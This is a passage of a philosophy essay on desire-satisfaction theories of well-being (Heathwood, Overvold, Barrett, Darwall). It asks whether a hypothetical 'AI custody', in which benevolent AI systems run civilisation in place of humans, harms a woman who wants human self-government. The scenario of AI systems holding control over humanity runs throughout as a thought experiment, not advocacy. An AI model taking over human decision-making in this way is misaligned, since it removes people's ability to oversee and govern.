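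Other studies record who people think should decide, but again not why. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports a two-wave survey in which the share of answers favouring a decision by humans alone rose from 18 to 25.5 per cent. In the second wave, the share was about 40 per cent for weighty matters such as releasing a prisoner or diagnosing an illness. People who want a human to decide about a prisoner may think that humans judge such cases better, or that a human should decide even if humans judge worse.

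Surveys can also blur the difference between wanting to run one's own life and wanting humanity to run its own. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) asked 3,594 people how far they agreed that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government", and that anonymous forces beyond their control make the decisions that affect their own lives. The average answers were 4.86 and 5.07 on a seven-point scale. The paper combined the two into one measure of lost control, which is reasonable for its purpose because people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the other. But Mara would agree with the statement about "we" and disagree with the one about her own life, and her case depends on that difference.

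None of these surveys separates wanting human control as a means from wanting it as an end. To do that, a pollster would have to describe AI systems certain to remain kind and competent, then ask whether people would still want humans to decide. The present evidence doesn't show how many people are like Mara.

### Wanting it and being drawn to it

Polls mostly record what people would support or choose. Heathwood (2019) argues in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that a theory of welfare should not count this kind of wanting.

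He borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man is longing for a walk in the country when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who depends on his company. He visits the acquaintance instead, with a sinking heart. He must have wanted to visit in one sense, because he was free to walk and chose not to, but in another sense he didn't want to at all.

Heathwood distinguishes behavioural desire from genuine attraction, and thinks that only genuine attraction bears on welfare. A behavioural desire is a disposition to act so as to bring something about, and its strength depends on what the person would choose over other things. Someone is genuinely attracted to a thing when they find it appealing and view it with some enthusiasm, and the strength of this desire is the strength of the appeal.

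His reason is that behavioural desire gives the wrong results in ordinary cases. For example, you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, but you pretend to be full so that your friend can have it, and you never regret it. If welfare consisted in getting what you would choose, giving up the slice would have been best for you, even though you plainly made a sacrifice. If it consists in getting what attracts you, you made a sacrifice because you went without the slice you craved. The proposal also fits Railton's principle, which ties a person's good to what she would find attractive, not to what she is disposed to pursue.

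Mara might support human control purely from duty, voting and marching for it because she believes that a species ought to take responsibility for its own future. But she isn't attracted to the thought of humans deciding about the oceans, or repelled by the thought of AI systems doing so. On Heathwood's view, losing human control then frustrates no desire that counts towards her welfare, although it defeats a cause she sincerely supports.

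It would be different if she loved the idea of human self-government. Heathwood objects only to counting ideals that a person subscribes to coolly or grudgingly. If she truly cares about an ideal, he thinks, it can be worse for her when it is not realised.

The two kinds of desire can differ greatly in strength. Heathwood describes a woman, Lois, who looks at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum and thinks that she wouldn't like to be eaten by a dinosaur. She would choose to avoid this above almost anything else, so her behavioural desire is very strong, but she knows it can't happen and feels nothing. Mara's wish may be a little like that, since she would give up a great deal for human control but doesn't think about it most days.

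If the 9 in Mara's ledger measures only what she would choose, and human control appeals to her with a strength of no more than 2, she loses 4 under custody. This also removes an awkward result of the unrestricted theory, which implied that she was better off lonely and uncomfortable in a world that humans govern than among her friends under custody. With an attraction of 2, the lonely life scores 3 and the comfortable one 15. She might still choose the lonely life, and we could now call that choice a sacrifice. But if human self-government attracts her with a strength of 9, the awkward result returns.

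One worry is that Heathwood excludes too much. He considers a being that plays chess to win but takes no interest in winning and wouldn't mind losing. He thinks victory benefits it no more than it benefited Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. A woman who had worked for human self-government for forty years from duty alone is a harder case. She would probably feel dismay or shame when self-government ended, and Heathwood can count these because being repelled by something is a genuine desire that it not be so. If she really felt nothing, it doesn't seem wrong to say that the loss set back her cause without harming her.

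Genuine attraction is also harder to measure than choice, which is partly why economists prefer choice. Heathwood answers that ease of measurement is no evidence that a theory of welfare is true. However, his proposal does not exclude the desire of a man who is thrilled by the idea that the number of atoms in the universe might be prime. Heathwood says he deals with such remote desires separately.

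### What a better informed Mara would want

Mara may be strongly attracted to human control and still be mistaken about it. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives examples of desires that better information would remove. He would stop wanting to see a man hanged, for instance, if he learned that the man was the defence lawyer and not the accused. Because of such cases, an informed-desire theory counts only what a person would want if she knew and vividly appreciated the relevant facts. These facts can't include what is good for her, since the theory is supposed to explain what makes things good for her.

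Heathwood credits Henry Sidgwick with perhaps the first thorough discussion of desire theories. Sidgwick considered the view that a person's good is what she would desire if she could foresee perfectly, in feeling as well as in thought, what it would be like to have it, but he did not finally accept it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applied a similar idea to whole lives. He held that a person's good depends on the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts.

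Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly and vividly, at the moments when they could affect her, and without anyone's praise, blame or authority to sway her. Brandt was especially suspicious of desires that people absorb from parents and teachers and never check against their own experience.

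Railton's version is based on what your fully informed self would want for you as you actually are. This informed self is now called an ideal advisor.

These versions may give different answers about Mara. Sidgwick's relies on a forecast of what it would be like to have what she wants. For Mara, a day under human control would be almost the same as a day under custody, since she would glue the same violins. Such a forecast might make human control seem hardly worth wanting, but only because it leaves out most of what she cares about. Brandt's procedure is a fairer test because it allows any relevant fact.

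Imagine that Mara spends a month reading history, a little each morning. She learns that few of the great changes were anybody's decision. Farming spread and cities grew without a plan, and the factories that warmed the climate did so without anyone choosing a warmer one. Most people who ever lived had no say in who ruled them. Her wish might dissolve, stay as it was, or grow stronger. If her other desires don't change, the results are these:

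| After full information | Strength of wish | Under AI custody | Under human control | Loss from custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wish dissolves | 0 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| It stays as it was | 9 | 8 | 26 | 18 |
| It grows stronger | 12 | 5 | 29 | 24 |

Mara might lose her wish if she had imagined humanity steering its course and then learned that it had mostly drifted. But much depends on what she wanted in the first place. If she wanted humanity to choose its course deliberately, human control as it really was would frustrate her wish too. She would score −9 for it in both worlds, so custody would not leave her worse off, even on the unrestricted theory. If she only wanted human beings to have the deciding influence, however clumsily they used it, history doesn't show that they lacked it. She might still stop wanting them to have it after reading how badly they used it.

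The same books might leave her unmoved. She may never have thought that humans governed well, only that they should be the ones governing. People who have won their country's independence often want to keep it through a long run of bad governments, even though they know how bad those governments are.

Her wish might also grow stronger. She could read how rival countries worked together to end smallpox, or how slowly and stubbornly people got rid of slavery, and come to value something she had taken for granted.

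We don't know which of these would happen to most people. In a survey by Bryson Gillette, 75 per cent of those who did best on a quiz about current AI capabilities saw the replacement of human decision-making as a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 49 per cent of those who did worst. This is weak evidence that information strengthens the wish for human control, because the high scorers were also readier to accept most of the reasons in favour of building it, such as creating abundance (71 per cent against 54), and people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI tended to have views like those of the low scorers. The quiz also tested only knowledge of what AI systems can do, which is a small part of what Mara would need to know.

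### Caviar and the contemptuous advisor

Informed-desire theories have a problem with people who lack the desires that information would give them. James Griffin, who did not like caviar, allowed that he might want it if he fully appreciated it. But giving him some now, before he had trained his palate, would not benefit him.

Mara's neighbour is in Griffin's position. She has never cared who runs civilisation. If a month of reading would give her a wish for human control with a strength of 9, the informed-desire theory implies that custody already makes her worse off by 18. Yet she wouldn't care if humans took back control tomorrow. The theory can also go wrong in the other direction. If full information would remove Mara's own wish, the theory implies that she has lost nothing, although she wants human control today and may want it for the rest of her life.

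Heathwood suspects that the theory has abandoned the idea that made desire theories attractive, which is that a person's good must engage her. Defenders can correctly point out that Railton's principle refers to what she would find attractive if she were rational and aware. But it is much easier to believe that nothing is good for Mara if it could never interest her than that something is good for her because it would interest a better-informed version of her.

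The ideal advisor is meant to solve this problem. Griffin's informed self may love caviar but not want it for the actual Griffin, who doesn't love it. In the same way, the neighbour's informed self could want human control but see no point in wanting it for the actual neighbour, who would get nothing from it. Mara's case is less clear, because her advisor might want human control very much, but for humanity and not for Mara. The theory needs an account of what it is to want something for a person, and more information can't supply one.

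The advisor might also be unfriendly. Heathwood imagines an informed self who finds his actual self's ignorance pathetic and wishes him ill. Mara's advisor, who knows all of human history and appreciates its importance, might see her happily varnishing a violin while humans lose control of civilisation, and decide that she deserves to be miserable. It would be absurd to conclude from this that misery is good for her.

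Requiring the advisor to be benevolent, the obvious remedy, seems to make the account circular, because a benevolent advisor wants what is good for Mara, and that is what the theory was supposed to explain. Describing benevolence as a feeling, such as a parent's tenderness, would avoid mentioning anyone's good. But tender parents often disagree about what would help their children, and the theory would still need a way to determine which of them was right.

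### Do actual desires need correcting?

Some philosophers think a theory of well-being doesn't need to appeal to informed desires. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, contrasts the "Knowledge-Modified" theory with the "Simple" theory, on which only the satisfaction of actual desires adds to a person's well-being. The Simple theory never excludes an actual desire just because the person would lack it in some imagined situation.

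The main reason for excluding some actual desires is that satisfying them can be disastrous, as it is for the thirsty walker who drinks from the poisoned stream. Heathwood replies that the drink is bad for the walker overall but not bad in itself. He compares two short stretches of life that both end before any sickness begins, one in which the walker drinks and one in which he stays thirsty. The first is surely better. Drinking is a mistake because the sickness that follows frustrates many of his other desires, and a theory of actual desires counts those too.

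The same reply covers much of what Mara might not know. If humans had stayed in charge, they might have caused a famine by mistake. Human control would then have been bad for her overall, but getting her wish could still have been good for her in itself. We can count the benefit of getting her wish and the harm of the famine separately, without asking what she would have wanted had she known about the famine.

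This leaves out desires that rest on a false belief about the thing desired. The blog post *Desires Based on False Beliefs* (2010) discusses a man who wants Joe to suffer because he wrongly believes that Joe injured him. If he wants Joe to suffer only as the guilty party, then an innocent Joe's suffering doesn't give him what he wants, and his desire needs no correction. If he would want Joe to suffer even if Joe were innocent, his desire is strange but doesn't depend on the mistake, and how it began seems irrelevant.

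We can ask the same about Mara, who grew up believing that humans managed their affairs fairly well. She may want human control only if it is competent. In that case, if custody replaced incompetent human control, she has lost little that she wanted. Or she may want human control whether or not it is competent, and then it doesn't matter that a flattering story first led her to want it. Either way, we learn more by asking exactly what she wants now than by guessing what she would want if she were fully informed.

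Some wishes escape this argument. Mara's might be unconditional and yet fade if she pictured clearly what human government involves. Heathwood's theory partly allows for this, because it requires that a person still want a thing while she has it. Sidgwick observed that some of the things we strive for disappoint us once we have them. If Mara lived under human government and found that it bored her, her score for that wish would be 0 instead of 9. Under custody she never has the chance to be bored by it, so she keeps the wish and scores −9. Her score is then 9 points lower than it would have been under human government, because custody kept her from becoming disillusioned.

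That result is odd, but perhaps not fatal. A man may adore a singer whom he would dislike if they met, and it still seems good for him to hear her sing. Defenders of actual desires can say that Mara's wish is hers in the same way, and that theories of welfare are about the person she actually is. I would not want to base a claim of serious harm on a wish that a few weeks of clear thinking would remove, but the objections to informed desires seem more damaging than this objection to actual ones.

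### Why information does not fix the scope problem

Counting only informed desires would not solve the problem of Parfit's stranger, even if every objection to doing so failed. A fully informed Parfit would still want the stranger cured, because information removes desires that depend on a mistake, and caring about a stranger is not a mistake.

Vivid knowledge could even make the problem worse. Parfit met one sick man, but someone who fully appreciated the relevant facts would know of millions and might want them all to recover. If all informed desires count, a person's welfare would depend on the health of people all over the world, most of whom they have never heard of.

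Sidgwick seems to have seen that requiring full information was not enough. He also restricted his view to what a man desires for himself, leaving out what he desires benevolently for others. Heathwood defends actual desires against the charge that they are ill-informed, but he admits in the same paper that the simple theory he defends is probably false, because of remote desires like those Parfit describes.

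Mara might want human control for its own sake, love the idea of it, and know everything about how humans have used it. A critic could accept all of this and still think that how civilisation is governed has no bearing on how well Mara's life goes, because her wish is still about humanity however much she learns.

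## Must a desire be about the person who has it?

If someone thinks Mara's wish has no bearing on how her life goes because it is about humanity, they are relying on the self-regarding restriction. This restriction counts only desires about the person herself or her own life. The philosopher Mark Overvold gave it a precise form while trying to explain how anyone could make a sacrifice.

### The father and the insurance policy

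Overvold's *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (1980) argued against theories on which a person's interest is whatever she most wants to do, all things considered, when fully informed. Richard Brandt had held such a theory, on which even a desire for someone else's happiness counts toward her own interest.

Overvold imagines a man who wants more than anything that his four sons attend an expensive private college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy. After careful thought, he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons finish their education and lead happy lives. Most of us would say he gave up his own good for theirs.

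For Overvold, an act of self-sacrifice has three features, which Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, sets out:

- The person expects to lose welfare by it.
- She does it voluntarily.
- She could have done something else that, as she correctly believes, would have been more in her interest.

Overvold admits that these conditions allow trivial losses to count, and that we usually keep the word for great ones, but his argument needs nothing stronger. It goes like this:

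1. If a person does something voluntarily, it is what she most wants to do.
2. If she is also fully informed, then on the theory he is attacking, what she most wants to do is what is most in her interest.
3. So whatever she does voluntarily and with full information is most in her interest, and she had no better option to give up.
4. It follows that nobody can ever knowingly and willingly make a sacrifice.
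5. But people plainly do, so the theory is false.

One objection to the first step is that people sometimes act from duty rather than desire. Overvold replies that he uses "want" for anything that moves a person to act, so someone who acts from duty wants to do his duty. This broad use of "want" later creates a problem for his proposal.

The conclusion is absurd because we distinguish selfish from unselfish people even when they all do what they most want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a soldier who gives his life by falling on a grenade with one who pushes someone else onto it to save himself. Both do what they most desire, but only the second is selfish. The economist Amartya Sen had already accused desire theories of "definitional egoism". Several philosophers of welfare, including Brandt, came to accept Overvold's criticism.

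Overvold saw two solutions. One was to return to hedonism and define a sacrifice as giving up pleasure, but he thought that knowledge and achievement also make a life go better. He preferred the second, which was to keep the desire theory but exclude some desires.

### A test of what the desire is for

Under Overvold's restriction, Mara's desire for something counts toward her interest only if it is logically impossible for that thing to be the case at a time when she doesn't exist. Her wish to glue a violin this morning passes, because nobody can glue a violin without existing. A wish for whales to survive fails, because there could be whales without her. The act most in her interest is the one she would most want to do if she knew everything about her options and were moved only by desires that pass.

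This rule allows the father's act to count as a sacrifice. His sons can attend college after he is dead, so the rule excludes his wish that they do so. His remaining desires, such as wanting to see his sons grow up, give him reason to stay alive. He therefore acts against his own interest, and the excluded desire explains why.

Overvold allows that the excluded things can affect a person's welfare. If the sons' failure to reach college would make their father miserable, he presumably wants to avoid that misery, and that desire counts.

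### Could people make sacrifices anyway?

Heathwood (2011) argues in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* that even the unrestricted theory allows self-sacrifice. Overvold is right if the best life for a person is the one she most wants to lead, but not if we judge each life by adding up the satisfactions and frustrations within it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the father's wish for his sons' education has a strength of 30, and that living another twenty years would bring him a net satisfaction of 10 a year from everything else. If he dies, he gains 30. If he lives, he loses 30 over the education but gains 200 from the rest of his life, for a total of 170. He knows all this and still chooses to die, because he now wants his sons to go to college more than he wants anything else. He therefore makes an enormous sacrifice, even though we have counted all his desires.

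Heathwood argues that a man could vividly appreciate those totals and still prefer the smaller one, because knowing what you will want later need not move you now. People who put off going to the dentist show this, but it doesn't require a weak will. He imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan a choice between two lives. In one, she has a taste for luxury and lives in it, while everyone else is miserable and she doesn't mind. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she doesn't care whether they do. The first life would satisfy far more of the desires she would have in it, but she chooses the second because she is benevolent now.

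Heathwood's reply shows that sacrifice is possible on the unrestricted theory, but not that Mara would be making one if she chose to be lonely and uncomfortable in a world that humans govern. If her wish for human control kept its full strength, the lonely life would be better for her on that theory, by 10 to 8, so choosing it would not be a sacrifice. In Heathwood's example, the father would eventually have got over his sons' missing college. If Mara would likewise get over the loss of human control, so that her wish faded from 9 to 6, the comfortable life would score 11 and choosing the lonely life would be a sacrifice.

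Heathwood discusses a similar case in which Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night, but helps at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. To tell whether this made her worse off, we have to count the desires she would have had at the disco, such as wanting to hear a particular song or dance with a particular partner, rather than the weaker longing for the disco she feels while serving soup. If she would have spent the whole evening at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, Heathwood doubts that she sacrificed anything.

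That seems right about Alice, but perhaps only because her evening at the disco would have been spoiled. Mara's wish is strong, but it doesn't spoil her days under custody, because she seldom thinks about who is in charge. So it is still natural to call the lonely life a sacrifice.

Mariqueo-Russell accepts Heathwood's way of adding up a life but thinks it misdescribes some sacrifices. Someone who spends a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution, when she could be in the park, may feel that she is acting against what she most wants now, not just what she will want later. Mariqueo-Russell explains this by arguing that desires do not always move us in proportion to their strength, so we can act on a weaker desire over a stronger one. Severe depression provides evidence for this. One man wanted so much to be at his son's wedding that he had electroshock therapy, although he had always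 hated the idea, but on the day he still could not get out of bed. If a strong desire can fail to move someone, presumably a weaker one can move them instead, and Mara might give up her comfort for a cause that she wanted less.

Mariqueo-Russell also doubts that we can explain every sacrifice by saying that the person was not genuinely attracted to what she did. A parent who dies to save her child from terrible harm may feel real enthusiasm about doing so, but her death is still a sacrifice.

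The philosopher Connie Rosati questions what Overvold means by a sacrifice. On her analysis, self-interest and self-sacrifice need not be opposed, so a desire theory can allow for sacrifice whichever desires it counts toward welfare. A woman who gives up her career to nurse her brother, for example, has given up a great deal even if her life turns out better for it. Heathwood would not call this a sacrifice if she ends up better off. He thinks that a donor who would feel so guilty about keeping her money that she would be worse off does not literally make a sacrifice by giving it away, though her gift may still deserve praise.

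In 1982 Brandt agreed with Overvold that some of his own desires must be ones that it is not in his interest to satisfy. But Brandt (1991), in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, finds the restriction counterintuitive and rejects the whole desire theory. He thinks that an event is not worthwhile for us if we do not like it when it occurs, and that the theory cannot sensibly explain what is good for someone whose desires change. He proposes instead that an event is good for a person to the extent that it gratifies her, counting only gratification she would still feel if she knew the relevant facts. Custody would then harm Mara only by depriving her of whatever enjoyment she would have got from human self-government, which may not be much, because she rarely thinks about it.

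If Heathwood or Rosati is right, the existence of sacrifice gives us no reason to exclude any desires. We might still want Overvold's restriction as an answer to the scope problem, if it separates the desires that bear on a person's welfare from those that do not.

### Two wordings of Mara's wish

Overvold's rule excludes Mara's wishes that humanity direct its own future and that it survive, because both could come true even if she had never been born. Only her desires for comfort and company and for running her daily affairs count, and they give her a score of 12 in either world. The rule also sensibly implies that choosing the lonely life under human control, which now scores −4, would be a large sacrifice.

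But suppose Mara puts her wish differently: "I want to live as a member of a self-governing humanity." This desire can be satisfied only if she exists, so it meets the restriction, and her loss is as large as it was on the unrestricted theory. In the last row of the table, she has both wishes, and the 9 is divided between them.

| What Mara wants | Under AI custody | Under human control | Loss from custody |
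|---|---|---|---|
| That humanity direct its own future (9) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| To live as a member of a self-governing humanity (9) | 3 | 21 | 18 |
| The first (6) and the second (3) | 9 | 15 | 6 |

So we need to know which of these she wants. We can ask whether she would still care about what happens after her death. That is more useful than asking her to choose a sentence, because few people pay attention to such differences when they say what they want.

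Suppose only two futures are possible. In one, humans stay in control for as long as Mara lives, and AI custody begins just after her death. In the other, she lives her whole life under AI custody, and humans then take back control permanently. If all she wants is to live as a member of a self-governing humanity, the first future gives her everything she wants. If she wants humanity to direct its own future, she would mind the first a great deal and might well choose the second. We can distinguish these desires without deciding whether anything that happens after her death could make her life go worse.

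I suspect that most people who care about human self-government would mind the first future, since it would be odd to care about humanity but not about what happens to it after one's own death. If Mara is like them, Overvold's rule excludes her main wish.

Mara may also have a wish about herself. Suppose a woman has waited all her life for her country to become independent, and learns that it will happen a year after she dies. She is glad that it will happen but sorry to miss it. Her gladness is evidence that she wants the country to be independent, and her sorrow is evidence that she wants to live in an independent country herself. If Mara would be sorry in the same way, Overvold's rule counts part of what she has lost.

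### Rewording anything at all

A rewording that can make Mara's wish count can also make far stranger desires count. Lukas used rewording against the vaguer rule that counts only desires about one's own life. It works even better against Overvold's rule, because his test is logical and can be met mechanically. Adding "and I exist" to any claim produces one that cannot be true unless you exist. A man who wants to live in a universe with a prime number of atoms therefore has a desire that passes, and so does someone who wants to live in a world where Napoleon's favourite colour was blue.

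A defender of the rule can reply that it applies to desires, not to the sentences that express them. The man who likes prime numbers wants the total to be prime, and he would be just as pleased for it to be prime long after his death. If so, he does not have the reworded desire, and the rule excludes the one he has. This is a good reply, and it covers nearly everyone likely to have such wishes.

Overvold's rule counts at full strength the desire of a man who truly wants to live in a universe with a prime number of atoms and does not care what the total is once he is gone. But anyone who thought the number of atoms irrelevant to his welfare would still think so after hearing that he cared about it only for his own lifetime. His existence is part of what he wants, but it is hard to see how that makes the number matter to his welfare.

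Mara's second wish seems more closely connected to her than the man's wish about the total number of atoms is to him. A member of a self-governing people has a certain standing among others, beyond being alive at the same time. But Overvold's test leaves out this standing, since it requires only that she exist. The man could even say that he too is part of what his wish is about, because the total includes the atoms he is made of.

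### Costly duties and neglected novels

Barrett raises another difficulty, which he credits to the philosopher David Velleman. Suppose a woman wants above all to do her duty, and doing it ruins her health. She cannot do her duty without existing, so the desire counts under Overvold's rule. If it is strong enough, the rule implies that ruining her health was in her interest and that she made no sacrifice, which is the kind of result Overvold wanted to avoid.

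Overvold's broad use of "want" makes this worse. He attributes sacrifices to desires for other people's welfare or for justice, which his rule excludes. But he also describes anyone who acts from duty as wanting to do his duty, and that desire is about the person himself. Brandt noticed that on Overvold's view, acting morally might never be against a person's interest if it was one of her major interests. He found this ingenious but a little counterintuitive.

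The same thing can happen to Mara. Suppose we replace her wish about humanity with an equally strong wish to do her own part in keeping humans in charge, and she can do it only by living the lonely, uncomfortable life. Under Overvold's rule, that life scores −8 + 4 + 9 = 5, while the comfortable life, in which she fails to do her part, scores 8 + 4 − 9 = 3. The lonely life is again better for her, so choosing it is again no sacrifice.

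One might try to divide such desires into a part about the person and a part about everyone else. Mariqueo-Russell gives the example of wanting to help someone learn to ride a bike, and buying them the bike at considerable cost. Because this desire is partly about the learner, it is hard to believe that satisfying it adds as much to the helper's welfare as satisfying an equally strong desire that was wholly about himself. Mariqueo-Russell uses the example against a simpler rule, which counts any desire with an "I" in it, but thinks that Overvold's rule faces a similar criticism. Overvold's rule cannot divide the desire, because what a person wants either requires her to exist or does not.

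In other cases the rule excludes too much. Take a novelist who wants people to appreciate her books. Readers could appreciate them even if she were dead, so her desire fails Overvold's test even while she is alive and readers are writing to her. Her pleasure in their letters counts toward her welfare, because she wants to feel it and must exist to do so, but their appreciation does not. Yet she has spent thirty years trying to write books worth reading, and it is hard to believe that what readers think of them affects her welfare only through the letters she receives.

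She could reword her wish as a desire to be a living author with appreciative readers. But most novelists would be dismayed to learn that everyone would throw their books away the day after their funeral. The reworded desire is at most part of what they want, just as it is for Mara.

Heathwood objects to the restriction for this kind of reason. He thinks that ignoring a person's desires about her children's success or her most cherished projects goes against the spirit of a desire theory. He asks how any theory of welfare could deny that an evening went well for a fan, in at least one respect, if his heart's desire was for his team to win and it won. Mara could make the same argument about her desire for humanity to keep control of its future. But the fan's case is persuasive partly because we picture him watching and cheering. If he slept through the match and never heard the score, it would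 be less obvious that the evening had gone well for him.

### What a tighter rule would leave out

Hooker (1991), in *Mark Overvold's Contribution to Philosophy*, finds the restriction appealing and argues that some modifications would make it more so. But it allows the wish to live in a universe with a prime number of atoms, which it should exclude, and it excludes the novelist's wish for readers, which it should probably allow. Tightening it to exclude the first wish makes it even harder to include the second.

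The tightest plausible rule would count only desires about a person's own body and mind, in keeping with Kagan's idea that nothing else can change her well-being. This would exclude the atoms under any wording, and it would exclude both versions of Mara's wish. But it would exclude much else:

| What someone wants | Overvold's rule | Only her body and mind |
|---|---|---|
| To be free of pain | Counts | Counts |
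| That her husband be faithful to her during their marriage | Counts | Does not count |
| That people think well of her | Does not count | Does not count |
| That people appreciate her books | Does not count | Does not count |
| To do her duty, whatever it costs | Counts | Does not count |
| To live in a universe with a prime number of atoms | Counts | Does not count |
| To live as a member of a self-governing humanity | Counts | Does not count |
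| That humanity direct its own future | Does not count | Does not count |

A husband's secret affair changes nothing in his wife's body or mind, so on the tighter rule it frustrates no desire that bears on her welfare. Anyone who thinks the deceived businessman is badly off will find this result wrong. Overvold's rule avoids it by counting her desire for her husband's fidelity, since she has to be alive for him to be faithful to her during their marriage.

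Both rules have trouble with the desire for a good reputation. In an example of Joel Feinberg's that Lukas quotes, someone spreads lies about a man among people whose good opinion he wants. The man never finds out, and the lies have no further effects. Feinberg thinks the lies harm him, because he wants a good reputation for its own sake as well as to avoid embarrassment and financial loss. The tighter rule excludes this desire because his reputation depends on what others think. Overvold's rule excludes it because people can think well or badly of the dead.

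A more moderate rule might count desires about a person's own relationships with other people. It could include the desires for a faithful husband and the good opinion of colleagues, while excluding those about the atoms and Napoleon's favourite colour. It might also include Mara's wish to live as a member of a self-governing humanity, if such membership is a relationship. Before custody she voted, obeyed laws that other people had made, and argued with her neighbours about elections. She and all these people had some standing to demand things of one another, though she has never met most of them.

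Suppose a neighbouring state annexes a man's country. He keeps his house and his job, and his new rulers treat him well, but he is now a subject and no longer a citizen. If he wanted to be a citizen, it seems natural to say that he himself has lost something, apart from whatever his country has lost. Anyone who agrees has a reason to say that custody harms Mara, insofar as she wanted to belong to a people that governed itself. But that wish would be fully satisfied even if humans gave up control on the day she died.

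## Can someone want humanity to stay in control for her own sake?

Two men in an occupied country may want its independence equally strongly. One hates being a subject and wants independence for himself. The other has got used to the occupation but wants independence for his grandchildren. The country could be independent even if neither man existed, so Overvold's rule excludes both desires. Barrett would treat them differently, because the men want the same thing for different people.

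### Who is the desire for?

Philosophers usually take a desire to have three parts: an agent who has it, an object (what the agent wants to be the case), and a strength. Barrett writes this as D(A, x, s). He adds a fourth part, the target, for whose sake the agent wants the object, which gives D(A, x, s, t).

He imagines a woman who is up for a prestigious award and accuses her father of wanting her to win only for his own sake. The accusation makes sense, and it could be true or false. Either way, the father has the desire, its object is that she wins, and it may be just as strong. Her complaint is therefore about something other than the desire's agent, object or strength.

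A person can also want one thing for the sake of several people. If you and a partner will share the credit for a project, you may want it to succeed entirely for your own sake, entirely for your partner's, or mostly for one and a little for the other. Some desires are for nobody's sake, such as a desire for there to be beauty in the world.

Saying that Mara wants human control "for its own sake" means only that her desire is intrinsic. It leaves open the desire's target, which is whom she wants it for. Intrinsic desires can have different targets, and Barrett illustrates this with a case in which a friend's child is in danger. You can want the child to be safe, and not as a means to anything, for the child's sake, for your friend's sake, or for no one's in particular. The case is a reply to a sceptic who explains targets in terms of means and ends. On the sceptic's account, the selfish father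 may want his daughter's award only as a means to the warm glow of having a successful child, and the unselfish father only as a means to her own glow. That explanation does not cover the desires about the friend's child, because they are all intrinsic.

On Barrett's theory of welfare, something is good for a person to the extent that she intrinsically desires it for her own sake. Under this own-sake restriction, the recovery of the stranger on the train does not benefit you, because you presumably want it for his sake. Barrett thinks this is still true if you have hoped for his recovery for years and hear the news when it happens. If Barrett is right, our reaction to Parfit's story does not depend on Parfit's ignorance, and custody is not bad for Mara merely because she knows about it.

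The restriction also does better than Overvold's rule in the case of the woman who ruins her health to do her duty. She makes a sacrifice if she wants to do her duty for other people's sake, or for no one's. If she wants to be an upright person for her own sake, doing her duty is good for her in that respect, much as finishing any other personal project would be.

### Dividing Mara's wish

Suppose Mara has grandchildren. She may want humans to direct the future for her grandchildren's sake, because they will have to live in it. Or she may want this for the sake of humanity as a whole. Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, suggests that if we can sensibly care about a species for its own sake, things can be good or bad for the species even if it has no desires. Mara may also want humans to stay in control for nobody's sake, as someone might think an altarpiece ought to hang in the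 church the artist painted it for, or she may want it for her own sake.

She could easily want it for several of these at once. Darwall remarks in an earlier article, *Self-Interest and Self-Concern* (1997), that he may want to give his children a good upbringing for his own sake as well as for theirs. Suppose that 4 of the 9 units in Mara's wish are for humanity's sake, 3 are for her grandchildren's and 2 are for her own. Only the last 2 count towards her welfare, so custody lowers it by 4 rather than 18.

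The table is based on the assumption that she wants comfort, company and control of her daily affairs for her own sake, and wants humanity to survive for humanity's sake.

| How the 9 units divide | Under AI custody | Under human control | Loss from custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for humanity's sake | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 for humanity's, 3 for her grandchildren's, 2 for her own | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| 3 for humanity's, 6 for her own | 6 | 18 | 12 |
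| All for her own | 3 | 21 | 18 |

The restriction also gives a more believable account of the lonely, uncomfortable life in a world that humans govern. With 2 units for her own sake, that life scores −8 + 4 + 2 = −2, against 10 for the comfortable life under custody. If she chose the lonely life, she would give up 12, which we could call a sacrifice. That life is better for her only if more than 8 of the 9 units are for her own sake.

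The units add up to 9 only for convenience. Barrett's theory doesn't require desires with different targets to share a fixed total, so Mara could come to care far more about humanity without wanting human control any less for her own sake. That would make her wish stronger, but her loss would still be 4.

Suppose all eight billion people want human control as strongly as Mara does, but each wants it only for the sake of the others. On this theory, custody then harms nobody, even though it frustrates billions of strong desires. This seems less odd if we consider a couple who go to the opera every month, each purely for the other's sake. If the opera house closed, neither would have lost anything, even though both had wanted to keep going. But the couple would presumably stop going once each learned the other's reason for going. If people still wanted human control after learning that nobody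 wanted it for their own sake, that would suggest they wanted it for the sake of humanity as a whole, or for no one's sake.

### How could anyone find out?

Mara's choices won't reveal the division. She would vote and march the same way whichever target she had in mind, just as both fathers would attend the award ceremony and clap. Asking her is not much better, since she may say "for humanity" because it sounds nobler than "for me", and she may never have thought about it.

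Her feelings are better evidence. Darwall points out that when someone we care about is suffering, we feel sad for him. A desire that he do well would not by itself explain that sadness, only our disappointment that he isn't doing well. So it matters whether Mara feels sorry for humanity or for herself when she thinks about custody. If she feels neither, and is simply dismayed that things are not as they should be, her wish may not be for anyone's sake.

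We could also take away one target at a time. Suppose her grandchildren tell her that they prefer custody, and she believes them. If her wish weakens from 9 to 6, about 3 units of it were probably for their sake. It is harder to test how much of the wish is for her own sake, because she can't stop being one of the people affected.

One of Barrett's examples suggests another test, which is whether someone could naturally ask for the thing as a favour to herself. A parent tells a child to wear a helmet, adding that this is not for the child's own good: "I want you to be okay selfishly; please wear a helmet for me." This sounds natural from a parent. The equivalent for Mara would be to ask the AI systems to give civilisation back to humans as a favour to her. From most people that request would sound absurd, which suggests that they don't want human control for their own sake, or not very much.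 But perhaps it sounds absurd only because the favour is so large.

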